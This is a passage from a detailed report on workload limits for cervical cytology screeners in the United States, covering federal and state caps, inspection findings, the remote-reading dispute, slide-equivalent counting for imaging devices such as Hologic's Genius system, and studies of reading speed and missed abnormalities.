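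The federal rescreen does not cover pathologists who do their own primary screening. Moriarty pointed out that a pathologist working alone would only be rechecking his own cases. New York requires these pathologists to have their negatives verified, for example by exchanging slides with a colleague or sending them out for a second review.

### Limits set by the states

States may set stricter limits than the federal government, and several do. The table shows the maximum number of Pap slides one person may read by eye, and the average time per slide if she reads that many in eight hours.

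| Jurisdiction | Maximum Pap slides per day | Minutes per slide |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | 100 | 4.8 |
| Maryland | 100 (adopts the federal limit) | 4.8 |
| Illinois | 100, with at most 400 in a five-day week | 4.8 on a full day, 6.0 over the week |
| California | 80 | 6.0 |
| New York, current standard | 80, or 96 with approval | 6.0, or 5.0 with approval |
| New York, proposed in August 2026 | 100 | 4.8 |

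*Section 1271* (2021) of the California Business and Professions Code sets the state's limit of 80 slides. Its last amendment took effect in January 2008. Unlike the state's limit in the 1980s, which screeners could volunteer to exceed, this one binds the cytotechnologist herself and counts her work for all employers. If a union represents the screeners, its agreement with the employer must include the workload limits.

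The same law requires laboratories to calculate every week how often each cytotechnologist finds an abnormal slide. This check takes little work and doesn't need a second reader. If two people read similar mixes of slides and one flags half as many as the other, that person is probably missing some, although the numbers in any one week will be small.

Illinois limits how many slides a screener can read in a week as well as in a day. A screener who reads 100 slides on each of the first four days of a five-day week can't read any on the fifth. This lets a laboratory deal with a sudden backlog while keeping the average at 80 slides a day. The rule took effect in July 1989, before there was a federal limit on the number of slides, and already had a daily limit of 100.

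Maryland adopts the federal number, but the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Quality Control* also forbids laboratories to pay piecework rates for examining slides, which Congress did not restrict in 1988. A screener who isn't paid per slide has less reason to rush. If her first employer pays her by the hour, she also has less reason to hide the slides she examines at a second job. A manager who wants the work finished may still pressure her.

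### New York's proposed change

New York currently allows a screener to examine up to 80 gynecologic slides in 24 hours. A screener who also examines other kinds of slides may examine 100 in total, including no more than 80 gynecologic slides. A laboratory director may raise the limit to up to 96 for a screener who examines only gynecologic slides. The director must base the decision on the screener's experience, documented accuracy and performance in proficiency tests, and must notify the state.

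The figure of 96 comes from the old statute. The New York Public Health Law's *Clinical Laboratories and Cytotechnologists Examining Pap Smears* (2022) set the limit at 80 cases with one slide each, or 50 cases with two slides each, unless the health department provided otherwise. The department could raise those numbers by up to 20 percent, which takes 80 to 96. An amendment that took effect on 13 December 2024 removed the numbers. The department now sets the limit, and its standards must be at least as stringent as the federal ones.

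In August 2026 the department proposed to use this freedom to raise the limit to 100 gynecologic slides, with at least eight hours spent examining them. The draft would also delete the separate rule for mixed work and the standard that allows 96 slides with approval. Supervisors would still have to set individual limits and reassess them at least every six months.

The draft gives no reasons. The state may plausibly have wanted to match federal rules, since it was doing the same with its requirements for laboratory directors. In *Laboratory Standards*, the Wadsworth Center, the part of the health department that regulates laboratories, invited comments until 4 September and listed the February 2026 standards as current in the meantime. On 2 September the state adopted other amendments to its laboratory regulations, but the Wadsworth Center (2026) mentions no change to slide limits in its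 summary of them.

A New York screener now starts at a limit of 80 slides and can go higher only if her director documents that she is accurate enough. Under the proposal, she could start at 100, and her supervisor would need a reason to lower her limit. If supervisors elsewhere leave at least 95 percent of their screeners at the maximum, most New York screeners would probably end up with a limit of 100 too, whether or not anyone had good evidence that they could manage it.

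In July 2026 CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for public comments on modernising the CLIA regulations, the federal rules for laboratories. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) lists the use of AI to interpret results among the topics, but not the workload limit for cytology.

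## How the limit is enforced and where enforcement fails

Whether a screener has kept to the limit depends on how many slides she examined in a day and how many hours she spent examining them. She normally records both numbers herself. The laboratory keeps her logs, and every couple of years an inspector may use them to calculate how many slides she examined per hour.

### Who inspects

CMS enforces CLIA, but state agencies do many of the inspections on its behalf. A laboratory can instead choose accreditation by a private body such as the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose inspections CMS accepts in place of its own. Either way, routine inspections happen about every two years, and a complaint can lead to an earlier one.

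CMS checks the accrediting bodies by re-inspecting a sample of the laboratories they have approved. CMS's *State Operations Manual* (2025) calls these visits validation surveys. They give CAP a reason to be strict, because CAP risks its standing with CMS if its results differ too much from the government's. Bredt, who inspected for CAP, told Paxton that he wanted any laboratory he inspected to be able to satisfy the toughest CMS inspector. He said inspectors from both organisations varied in what they emphasised, although by 2010 CMS was going through workload logs line by line.

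Inspectors ask for each screener's individual limit, proof that the supervisor has reassessed it every six months, and the daily records of slides and hours. They may also reread slides that the laboratory reported as negative. They list any violations in a statement of deficiencies. MLO's *Recent CLIA updates* explains that the laboratory uses this statement to develop its plan of correction.

### A screener over the limit in San Antonio

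In June 2024 inspectors visited Pathology Reference Laboratory in San Antonio. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) for that visit lists many problems, including the workload of one of the laboratory's five cytotechnologists, identified only as Cytotechnologist A. Cytotechnologist A's individual limit was equivalent to about 64 slides in a full day, well below the legal maximum. The inspectors checked the daily tallies for February and March and found that Cytotechnologist A had examined slides on 47 days and exceeded the individual limit on 32 of them.

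The table shows five of those days. The last column applies the general legal maximum of 12.5 slides an hour to the recorded hours.

| Date in 2024 | Hours screening | Slides examined | Allowed by individual limit | Allowed by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 8.0 | 100 | 64 | 100 |
| 13 February | 1.98 | 26 | 15 | 24.8 |
| 14 February | 3.57 | 46 | 28 | 44.6 |
| 20 March | 4.75 | 83 | 38 | 59.4 |
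| 25 March | 4.25 | 54.5 | 34 | 53.1 |

Cytotechnologist A exceeded their individual limit on 32 days. On four of those days, they also exceeded the general legal maximum. One of the four was 20 March, when they averaged less than three and a half minutes a slide. No daily total exceeded 100, so a manager who looked only at the totals would have found nothing wrong.

Over the 32 days, the tallies add up to 1,871 slides, against an allowance of 1,349. If the recorded hours are right, this is clear evidence that someone read too many slides, but not that the screener missed disease. The inspectors found one Pap slide with a more serious lesion than the laboratory had reported, but it dated from 2023, and they did not identify who had read it.

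Most supervisors apparently leave the individual limit at 100, but this one presumably had a reason to lower it by more than a third. The laboratory then let the screener exceed the lower limit on two days out of three. On three of those days the tally was exactly 100 slides in exactly eight hours, which suggests that the screener or the laboratory was still working to the legal maximum.

The inspectors also made a mistake, giving the individual limit as 7.5 slides an hour but calculating the daily allowances at eight. If 7.5 was correct, the allowances were too high, and some of the other 15 days may also have been violations.

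Two pathologists at the laboratory had also begun doing primary screening of nongynecologic slides about two months before the visit. Nobody had set workload limits for them or recorded how many slides they read and over how many hours, so it is impossible to tell whether they read too many.

### Hours worked out from slides

Cytology Pathology Services in Indianapolis kept workload records, but they were useless because nobody recorded how long the laboratory's only pathologist actually spent on cases. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2021) reports how the laboratory manager explained the records to inspectors in May 2021. The manager printed a list of the cases the pathologist had reported, counted each case as one slide, and used the total to calculate how long the pathologist should have spent on them.

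Hours calculated this way can never show that someone read too fast. If one day's list had 50 cases and the manager assumed the legal pace of 12.5 slides an hour, the record would show four hours of screening. The prorating formula allows a maximum of 50 slides in four hours, so an inspector would find the pathologist exactly within the limit, even if the reading had taken one hour. The slide count was also unreliable, because it left out any additional slides the laboratory had prepared for a case.

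The inspectors reread 416 slides from 385 cases that the laboratory had reported as negative. They disagreed with two of the reports, because one slide showed a low-grade lesion and another had too few cells to judge. The pathologist agreed with them on both. These results are fairly reassuring about the quality of the diagnoses. The inspectors found no evidence that the pathologist had read too many slides, but the laboratory's records could not have shown whether this had happened.

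Keystone Urology Specialists, a practice in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, had no workload records for more than two years, according to CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024). Two pathologists there did primary screening of nongynecologic specimens, such as urine. One told inspectors in March 2024 that neither wrote down when they examined slides, how many they examined or how long it took. The inspectors reread 520 negative slides and found three that the pathologists should have reported as unsatisfactory, but no missed cancer.

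The practice probably handled only about 20 cases a week, based on its case numbers. Neither pathologist is likely to have come near 100 slides in a day, though either could have exceeded the hourly pace on a few slides.

Of the three inspections, only the one in San Antonio showed that someone had read too many slides. All three found pathologists without proper records. Moriarty had told Paxton in 2010 that some pathologists did not realise the workload rules applied to them when they did the primary screening. In Indianapolis, the pathologist was also the laboratory's director and technical supervisor, and so was responsible for setting their own limit.

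### What happens after a breach

A statement of deficiencies is not itself a penalty, but the laboratory has to correct the problems and show the inspectors that it has. In the CMS inspections that Bredt had seen, a laboratory whose screener exceeded a limit had to rescreen every slide that person had read that day and submit evidence of the rescreening before it could pass. If CMS applied that remedy to all 32 days in San Antonio, the laboratory would have to reread 1,871 slides, nearly 19 full days of work for one screener.

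Rereading the whole day's slides makes sense for patients, because nobody can tell afterwards which slides got too little attention. But rereading cannot undo all the harm. The second reader may miss the same lesions, and if the inspection comes a year later, a woman whose slide was misread has spent that year thinking she was healthy.

CMS can go further when a laboratory fails one of the broad requirements called conditions, as all three of these laboratories did for cytology. Under the *State Operations Manual*, CMS can dictate a plan of correction, impose a fine, or have the state monitor the laboratory on site. CMS can also stop Medicare payments and limit, suspend or revoke the certificate that the laboratory needs to operate. The laboratory can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

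Officials can choose from a much wider range of penalties than they could before 1988. A moderate penalty is a more credible threat than expulsion from Medicare, but it can deter only laboratories that expect to be caught.

### Breaches that nobody notices

Bredt told Paxton that he had "never, ever seen a lab that has caught someone screening too many slides". When he found a breach with his calculator, the laboratory was completely surprised. This is one inspector's experience from 16 years ago, but the San Antonio laboratory fits the pattern. Inspectors also cited it for having no procedure to check its workload records against the prorated limits.

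Bredt thought the recording forms might be to blame. They make it easy to see whether a daily total is over 100, but someone has to work out how many slides the recorded hours allow. In his experience, the laboratories that exceeded limits were either pushing their staff very hard or handling so few slides that they had never set up a proper system. A spreadsheet that did this calculation automatically would probably solve the problem for the low-volume laboratories, but a laboratory that profits from fast reading has less reason to install one.

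False hours are harder to detect than bad arithmetic. An inspector can compare the number of slides in a log with the laboratory's reports to doctors, but a screener's hours at the microscope may be recorded only in her own entry. Suppose she reads 60 slides in four and a half hours. The legal maximum for that time is 56, so the laboratory may have to reread all 60. If she records 4.8 hours instead, her log is within the limit. She could add the extra 18 minutes dishonestly or by forgetting to subtract a coffee break. The prospect of rereading 60 slides gives both her and her employer a reason not to check her hours closely.

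Slides read at a second job are just as hard to check, because the laboratory relies on the screener to report them. An inspector who suspected she had left some out would need the other employer's logs for the same dates.

Inspectors also check the records for only some days. In San Antonio they checked two months of Cytotechnologist A's tallies. If that is typical and inspections are two years apart, a breach on a given day has about a one in twelve chance of being in the months they check. They would probably catch a screener who exceeds her limit every week, as they did in San Antonio, but would probably miss one who exceeds it twice a year.

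These weaknesses mostly affect the hourly limit. The maximum of 100 is easier to enforce, because a laboratory that reports 250 slides under one screener's name has broken it whatever hours she claims. The worst practices of the 1980s would therefore be hard to hide today, unless the screener divided the slides between employers. A screener can much more easily hide that she spends four minutes on each slide instead of 4.8.

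### The dispute over reading slides at home

The 1988 law also restricts where screening takes place, and since September 2025 CMS and much of the profession have disagreed about what the restriction covers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS allowed laboratory staff to read slides outside the laboratory, including at home. It ended this for glass slides in May 2023 but continued to tolerate remote reading of digital images. CAP's *CMS Allows Pathologists and Lab Personnel Ability to Review Digital Slides Remotely* reports that CMS extended the permission to staff who were not pathologists.

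On 23 September 2025 CMS gave laboratories six months' notice that it would stop tolerating remote reading in cytology. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Post-Public Health Emergency (PHE) Guidance* (2025) allows the practice to continue only if the remote location has its own CLIA certificate, so a pathologist who reads cytology images at home must have her home certified as a laboratory. A pathologist who reads images of surgical tissue can work at home under the main laboratory's certificate.

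CMS treats cytology and tissue differently because the statute requires "that all cytological screening be done on the premises" of a certified laboratory and has no equivalent rule for tissue. CMS staff said the agency lacked the authority to make its pandemic exception permanent, according to the American Society for Clinical Pathology's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025). In *CMS action on remote sign-out raises questions. Here are the answers*, CAP accepted that the new policy was consistent with the law.

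In the same guidance, CMS describes securely accessed cytology images as an extension of the laboratory, because viewing them requires no microscope or other laboratory equipment. CMS didn't argue that reading the images remotely was less accurate.

ASCP and seven other organisations objected in a joint letter, *Continuation of Remote Digital Cytology Review under CLIA Enforcement Discretion* (Association for Pathology Informatics, 17 November 2025). They pointed out that the specimen never leaves the laboratory and that the same safeguards already protect remote reading of surgical pathology. They also warned that a shortage of pathologists and cytotechnologists made remote reading essential for rural areas. The warning is plausible, but the letter gives no figures for how many patients would be affected.

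Remote reading could make the workload limit easier to enforce. Nobody could see how many glass slides a screener read at home, or how fast, but the organisations describe digital viewing systems as secure and audited. If such a system records when a reader opens and closes each image, an inspector would have better evidence of the reader's hours than a handwritten log provides.

This would be a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't answer CMS's claim that the law forbids the exception. ASCP (2026) tries to answer that claim with a narrower argument. It concedes that the statute prevents cytotechnologists from screening images at home, but argues that interpreting a slide is different from screening it, so the statute does not require a pathologist to be in the laboratory to interpret one. ASCP met CMS on 13 February 2026 and, at the agency's suggestion, submitted the argument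 formally six days later. It expected to wait at least several months for a response.

The statute seems to favour ASCP, since it refers only to screening. But CMS also relies on its own regulation, which requires cytology slides to be "evaluated" on the premises, and that word appears to cover interpretation as well. CMS could change the regulation without new legislation. It would have to define the exception by task rather than by profession, because pathologists sometimes do the primary screening themselves, as they did in Indianapolis and Lancaster.

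The restriction took effect on 23 March 2026. New York applied it from the same date, and the New York State Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2025) requires sites that review digital cytology slides to hold a state permit. CMS has since told CAP that the restriction also covers remote adequacy checks, in which a pathologist determines whether a sample contains enough material for a diagnosis. The off-site location needs its own certificate, but the check does not count as a separate examination toward the workload limit, according to CAP's *CMS clarifies remote cytology practices for laboratories*.

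Pathologists have continued to object. In May 2026 the council of an association of pathology directors argued in the journal *Nature Medicine* that years of experience had shown that remote interpretation is safe with proper oversight. Like ASCP, the council stressed that screening would still take place in a certified laboratory. CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026), which summarises the council's argument, described the restriction as still in force in July.

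That month, federal agencies requested comments on the CLIA rules, including on whether facilities that only interpret data or digital images need their own certificates. Comments were due by 14 September, and Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) notes that the request does not commit the agencies to issuing new rules. New rules could allow pathologists to interpret slides at home if ASCP is right about the statute. Congress would have to change the law to let cytotechnologists screen at home without a separate certificate, as even ASCP's reading implies.

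## Counting slides when software chooses what to look at

The health department set its limit of 100 slides for people who searched each whole slide by eye. Since 2003 laboratories have been able to buy devices that search the slide first and direct the screener to a small part of it. Murphy and colleagues describe this image-guided reading as the current standard in the United States. Most slides take much less time to screen this way, so counting each one as a full slide would waste much of the benefit. Regulators took several years to agree on a reason for counting them as less.

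### The first imaging devices

The FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003. A computer analyses the stained slide and selects 22 fields of view, small areas containing cells of interest. A microscope with a motorised stage then takes the screener to each field in turn. If all 22 look normal, she reports the slide as negative without looking at the rest of it. If anything looks abnormal, she has to examine the whole slide. The FocalPoint GS Imaging System, which Becton Dickinson brought out in 2008, works similarly but shows her only ten fields, ranked by the software.

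In a field-of-view review, the screener therefore fully examines only a small part of the slide. If the software passes over the abnormal cells, she never sees them, however much time she has. This does happen. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) reports that CMS inspectors had found both devices had problems with certain types of abnormal cells and with unsatisfactory slides.

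The manufacturers tested each device against manual screening in four American laboratories. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) explains that screeners in these trials could not look even briefly outside the selected fields, because that would have made the software seem more accurate than it was. The devices only had to match manual screening, since their expected advantage was speed.

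The workload limits came from the same trials. Researchers recorded how many slides each screener read and how many hours she worked each day. They dropped days of less than four hours and the data of any screener whose accuracy fell. They then took an hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile and multiplied it by eight. This gave 200 slides a day for the ThinPrep system and 170 for FocalPoint, and the FDA allowed those figures on the labels.

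These limits extrapolate a fast, accurate screener's pace to eight hours without a break, so nobody had to read 200 slides in a day to establish that figure. Faison, who worked at the FDA, considered the extrapolation acceptable for an upper limit but not as a guide to everyday productivity. The extrapolation makes each screener's individual limit more important, because under the general limit alone, a slower screener could lawfully be given a number of slides that only the fastest had justified.

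### How inspectors came to count differently

The limits of 200 and 170 also depended on how many slides needed a full manual review. That share was 22 percent in the ThinPrep trial and 31 percent in the FocalPoint trial, where the researchers had added abnormal slides. Yet the labels let laboratories count every slide on the device once, whether the screener looked at a few fields or went on to read the whole slide.

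Faison gave the example of a laboratory where half of 200 slides need a full reading. The 100 full readings alone reach the CLIA maximum, and the screener has also looked at the fields on the other 100 slides, but her workload is still within the limit according to the label.

Inspectors disagreed about what to do with such a log. Moriarty told Paxton that CMS inspectors counted one way, while CAP inspectors accepted up to 200 slides as long as the laboratory kept its imaging records separate from its manual ones. A screener who went from the selected fields to the whole slide could not tell whether to count it as half a slide or one. Moriarty had also heard rumours of owners telling screeners that they could not go home until they had finished 200 slides, though she knew of no laboratory that did this.

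CMS asked the FDA to clarify the policy in August 2009. The FDA did so in a notice the following year, which Paxton dates to 27 July and Gagnon to October. The FDA notice gives one set of counts for both devices:

| What the screener does | Slide equivalents |
|---|---|
| Field-of-view review only | 0.5 |
| Full manual review only | 1 |
| Field-of-view review, then full manual review | 1.5 |

The total may not exceed 100 slide equivalents over a workday of at least eight hours. The FDA also made the manufacturers revise their labels. This gave the new count legal force, because CLIA requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for these devices.

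Suppose a screener reviews only the selected fields on 80 slides, and both the selected fields and the full slide on another 20. Her total is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70 slide equivalents. Although she has examined 100 slides, she has 30 equivalents left, enough for 60 more slides whose selected fields all look normal or 20 more that need both kinds of review. At the legal maximum of 12.5 equivalents an hour, the first 100 slides must take her at least 5.6 hours.

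The weights come from the trials. Faison started from the 4.8 minutes that the law allows for a manual reading. If a screener can get through 200 slides in eight hours and reads 22 percent of them in full, each field-of-view review must take about 1.35 minutes, and a field-of-view review plus a full reading about 6.15. Dividing by 4.8 gives weights of 0.28 and 1.28. The FDA raised these to 0.5 and 1.5, which Faison called a "simpler and safer approach".

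The FocalPoint trial offers a check on this derivation, which looks circular because the 4.8 minutes is a legal pace rather than a measurement. The same two times also fit that trial's figures of 170 slides and 31 percent. Solving for both times from the two trials together, without using the 4.8 minutes, gives about 4.7 minutes for a full reading and about 1.4 for a field-of-view review. This is fairly reassuring, although it assumes that ten fields take as long to review as 22.

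Rounding up made the limit considerably stricter. With the ThinPrep trial's mix of slides, the new count allows about 139 slides a day, down from 200 under the label. If 42 percent of a laboratory's slides need both reviews, the trial's weights would allow 142 slides a day and the FDA's weights about 108. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology still thought this too lenient and in 2011 recommended a maximum of 70 slides a day.

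### The cost of flagging a slide

Under the 2010 rule, flagging a slide triples its cost against the cap, from 0.5 to 1.5 slide equivalents.

A screener who flags 10 percent of her slides can screen at most about 167 a day. The maximum falls to about 143 if she flags 20 percent, and to 125 if she flags 30 percent. A screener who is paid by the slide or has a backlog therefore has a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is probably normal. The rule also discourages false alarms, but those do less harm than a missed abnormality that nobody rechecks.

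Robert Bredt told Paxton that some people in the field wanted a flagged slide to count as one slide. They argued that a screener should not be penalized for finding an abnormality, and that she already has a general impression of the slide when she starts the full reading. Bredt saw some merit in these arguments.

Counting each flagged slide as one would allow more work than fits into the day, because the full reading takes time. At the trial's 6.15 minutes each, 100 flagged slides would take more than ten hours. A flagged slide took about 4.6 times as long as an unflagged one in the trials, but the rule only triples its count. Because of the extra time, a hurried screener would have a reason to avoid flagging slides even without a cap.

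A laboratory could remove the incentive the count creates by counting every slide on the device as the same fraction of a slide, based on how often its screeners usually need a full reading. At the ThinPrep trial's 22 percent, that fraction would be 0.72. Flagging one more slide would then not add to that day's count. The old labels also used a flat count, but with one figure for the whole country, which was wrong wherever abnormal slides were more common. A local figure would need regular updating, and inspectors would have to check it.

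A supervisor could get some idea of whether screeners respond to the incentive by comparing how often a screener flags slides on days when she finishes close to her limit and on quieter days.

### The Genius system

Hologic's successor to the ThinPrep system removes much of this penalty. The FDA authorised the Genius Digital Diagnostics System in 2024, through a route for devices with no close predecessor. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes how it works. A scanner makes an image of the whole sample, which has more than six billion pixels and shows between 5,000 and 100,000 cells. A neural network, software that learns to recognise patterns from examples, then picks out the cells that seem most relevant to a diagnosis.

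The screener sees these cells on a monitor as a gallery of five rows with six images each, and can call up six more for each row. The first four rows give priority to abnormal cells, then to cells that show whether the sample is adequate. The last row shows any infectious organisms. She must view the whole gallery because the images are not ranked. She can also navigate the whole-slide image, and if she is still uncertain, she should examine the glass slide under a microscope. The software does not keep learning from the cases it processes.

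With the older devices, a screener who finds one abnormal field must read the whole slide, but with Genius she can reach a diagnosis from the gallery even when the cells are abnormal. A case reviewed only on screen counts as half a slide, so she may review up to 200 in a day of at least eight hours. If she also reads the full glass slide, the case counts as 1.5. In one of the FDA's examples, a screener reviews 180 cases only on screen and another six both on screen and on glass, for a total of 90 + 9 = 99 slide equivalents.

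Flagging a case no longer uses up any extra allowance, but fetching the glass slide still triples the amount the case uses. A screener who can't decide from the images therefore has a reason to settle for her best guess, even though the instructions tell her to go to the microscope in that situation.

### The accuracy trial

Hologic tested the system on 1,994 slides from four American laboratories. At each site, three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist independently read all of that site's slides three times, first by eye, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System and finally with Genius. At least 14 days passed between rounds, and the researchers shuffled the slides each time. As in ordinary practice, the pathologist saw only the cases that the cytotechnologist considered abnormal or unsatisfactory.

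A separate panel of three such teams supplied the correct answers. When no two teams agreed on a slide, their pathologists examined it together. The panel judged 1,960 slides satisfactory, which gave 5,880 readings by each method.

The table shows results from the device's instructions, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024). Specificity is the share of slides without the abnormality that the readers placed below the threshold. In the top row, this is the share of normal slides that they reported as normal.

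| Abnormality at least as serious as | Sensitivity by eye | Sensitivity with Genius | Specificity by eye | Specificity with Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical cells of uncertain significance | 90.1% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Low-grade lesion | 84.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| Atypical cells, possibly high-grade | 79.6% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| High-grade lesion | 74.0% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
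| Cancer | 66.7% | 66.7% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gains in sensitivity are statistically significant in the three middle rows but not in the top row. The losses of specificity are significant in all of the first four rows. If 50 of 1,000 routine slides were abnormal, then at the lowest threshold Genius would catch about one more of them than reading by eye and raise about 12 more false alarms.

The row for high-grade lesions counts a lesion as missed even if the team recognised it as abnormal but gave it a milder label. The worst error for the patient is a negative report. Teams reported high-grade lesions as negative in 23 of 762 readings with Genius and the same number by eye, so most of the gain for these lesions was in grading. Across all abnormal slides, negative reports fell from 210 to 177 out of 2,127 with Genius, mainly because teams missed fewer low-grade lesions and fewer atypical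 cells that might be high-grade. For cancer, negative reports rose from one to four out of 96, too few to draw a conclusion from.

Results also differed widely between laboratories, which the totals don't show. At Site 2, sensitivity fell at every threshold, from 93.2 to 87.7 percent for any abnormality and from 87.4 to 77.5 percent for high-grade lesions. Specificity for any abnormality improved slightly there, so the readers may have become more reluctant to call a slide abnormal.

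Site 3 had the opposite result. Its teams recognised 54.4 percent of high-grade lesions by eye and 83.8 percent with Genius. This laboratory accounts for nearly all of the overall gain in that row. At the other three sites combined, the teams correctly classed 524 of 654 readings as high-grade or worse by eye and 528 with Genius. For low-grade lesions or worse, those three sites had 1,079 correct readings by eye and 1,077 with Genius.

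So the system seems to have helped the weakest manual readers a lot and everyone else very little. That would still be valuable, since a woman cannot choose who reads her slide. But the benefit would be narrower than the averages suggest, and a laboratory that already reads well could lose accuracy. Hologic itself warns that performance may vary from site to site and tells laboratories to set their workload limits accordingly.

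Another weakness is that the teams always used Genius last, after they had seen every slide twice. Two weeks is probably long enough to forget most slides, but perhaps not the most striking ones.

Most American laboratories that adopted Genius would be replacing an older imaging device rather than reading by eye. Compared with one such device, the ThinPrep Imaging System, Genius was 3.6 percentage points more sensitive for high-grade lesions and about equally sensitive for abnormalities as a whole, but its specificity was 1.6 to 2.2 points lower.

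### Why half a slide?

The FDA justified counting a Genius case as half a slide by saying that cytotechnologists in the trial diagnosed cases accurately and more efficiently than with a full manual review. The trial broadly supports the accuracy claim, except at Site 2. Eleven of the 12 cytotechnologists had a median reading time below 2.4 minutes, the average time available per case at 200 cases a day. These figures would have made it hard to defend counting a Genius case as a whole slide.

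The trial results do not show that anyone can read 200 cases in a day and stay accurate. The cytotechnologists were not working on the trial full time, and the FDA reports no results by hour of the day or by the number of cases already read, though the earlier trials did measure output over days of four hours or more. At 200 cases a day, a screener looks at 6,000 gallery images, or one every 4.8 seconds for eight hours, not counting any extra images she calls up. If fatigue depends on the number of judgements rather than the time spent, counting each case as half a slide could understate the load.

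The trial also had an unusually high share of abnormal slides. The panel found 36 percent of the satisfactory slides abnormal, compared with 7.3 percent in the trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System. A reader who finds something on about a third of slides has less trouble staying alert than one who may see a dozen or more normal slides in a row.

The FDA also does not show how it got from the reading times to 0.5. It gave the older devices the same number in 2010, as a cautious rounding of 0.28. The number may be a cautious allowance for time per case with Genius as well, but it is a poor guide to fatigue.

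### Results from routine use

Evidence from ordinary laboratories has begun to appear, though much of it comes from people with ties to Hologic. In a study of 1,500 routine cases by Murphy and colleagues, the readers agreed with the laboratory's original report on 92.0 percent of negative cases with Genius and 96.1 percent with the older ThinPrep Imaging System. Of the 87 abnormal cases, they agreed on 74 with Genius and 66 with the older system, but that difference could easily be chance. The cytotechnologists sent 247 cases to a pathologist with Genius and 153 with the older system. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Genius, because the laboratory normally used the older system and its original reports would tend to agree with it.

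The same laboratory later adopted Genius for routine work. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the laboratory's records from before and after the change. Cases per cytotechnologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day. Of eight cytotechnologists tracked individually, six averaged more than 100 cases a day afterwards. The total number of cases hardly changed, but the laboratory needed 8.1 cytotechnologists a day instead of 10.4.

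The busiest of the eight screeners averaged 122.5 cases a day. If she seldom needed to look at the glass slide, that counts as only about 61 slide equivalents, far below the cap. A limit of 200 may restrain an extreme employer, but something else determined the pace in this laboratory.

The share of cases reported as abnormal rose from 4.9 to 6.4 percent. Weatherhead and colleagues see this as a sign of better detection, but they had no biopsy results to confirm it. The lower specificity in the trial suggests that some of the increase is false alarms, and the researchers mention that the staff were still learning the system. They also cite a 2025 study of 596 cases by Doxtader and colleagues, which used biopsy-confirmed disease and found that Genius detected more severe disease than the microscope did. A Hologic employee co-wrote the workload study.

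The review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports what it describes as an independent validation on 890 Pap tests at an American institution. Sensitivity for any abnormality was between 98.2 and 100 percent. But the researchers counted a result as correct when at least two of three pathologists using the system agreed on it, whereas in routine screening a cytotechnologist working alone reports most negatives.

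Some slides have to go back to the microscope for technical reasons. CAP Today's *Technical considerations during validation of Genius digital diagnostic system* (2026) summarises a study in which the scanner could not process 13 of 909 archived slides, mostly because long storage had scratched them. When a screener reads such a slide by eye, it counts as a full slide toward her limit. The problem should matter less for fresh slides.

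### Workload in the FDA's decision

The FDA considered workload when it authorised Genius. Its decision summary includes the half count, the formula for mixed work and a reminder about individual limits. Hologic repeats all three in its instructions, which laboratories have to follow.

But the FDA's list of risks to health does not include excessive workload. Its two entries both concern false results, caused either by the device failing to present abnormal cells correctly or by the user misinterpreting the images or operating the device wrongly. The second entry would cover a tired reader who overlooks an abnormal cell, but the FDA lists testing, training and labelling as the safeguards against it and does not mention how many cases she reads.

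The FDA also imposed special controls, which are binding requirements for every device of this type. They are in the letter granting Hologic's request, so the decision summary alone does not show whether any of them concerns workload. The FDA classification entry for these devices lists the ordinary 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Unless the special controls require workload data, a competitor might be able to adopt the half count without testing how many cases a person can read accurately in a day.

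## Whether reading fewer slides finds more disease

The most direct test of whether a workload cap prevents misses is to have the same people read similar slides at different speeds and check what they overlooked. Two small American studies came close to this. Both used imaging devices, so they are only indirect evidence about reading whole slides by eye, and the health department set its 100-slide limit for reading by eye.

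### Three screeners in Indianapolis

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) followed three screeners for eight weeks at a laboratory that processed about 90,000 Pap tests a year. The screeners, who had between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience, read 9,667 slides on the ThinPrep Imaging System. The researchers relieved them of all other duties, including the clerical checks that normally took about a minute a slide.

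The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, and for the next three they read as fast as they felt was safe. For the last two weeks, each had a target about 15 percent above her average from the previous three weeks. The laboratory's other screeners reread every slide.

The average load rose from 87.8 to 118.5 slides a day, and the share of slides called abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent. The rereading found 11 missed abnormalities from the first stage and 21 from the last, or 3.8 and 7.0 percent of the abnormal slides. If the rereading caught every miss, sensitivity fell from about 96 to 93 percent. But second readers also overlook many abnormalities. If they caught only 30 percent of the misses, as in an earlier trial by Renshaw and two others, true sensitivity was a little under 90 percent at the usual pace and about 80 percent at the fastest.

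The rise in misses could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues also report a highly significant result, but they got it by tripling the number of misses to allow for those the second readers overlooked. This treats estimated misses as if they had been observed, so the original figure is more reliable.

The fall in the rate of abnormal slides is also less certain than it looks, because the figures for the last stage are inconsistent. The counts for the individual screeners total 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6 percent, but the summary gives 300 abnormal slides and a rate of 8.3 percent. The fall from 10.4 percent is probably real if 267 is right (p is about 0.02), but if 300 is right, the rate was 9.7 percent and chance could easily explain the difference.

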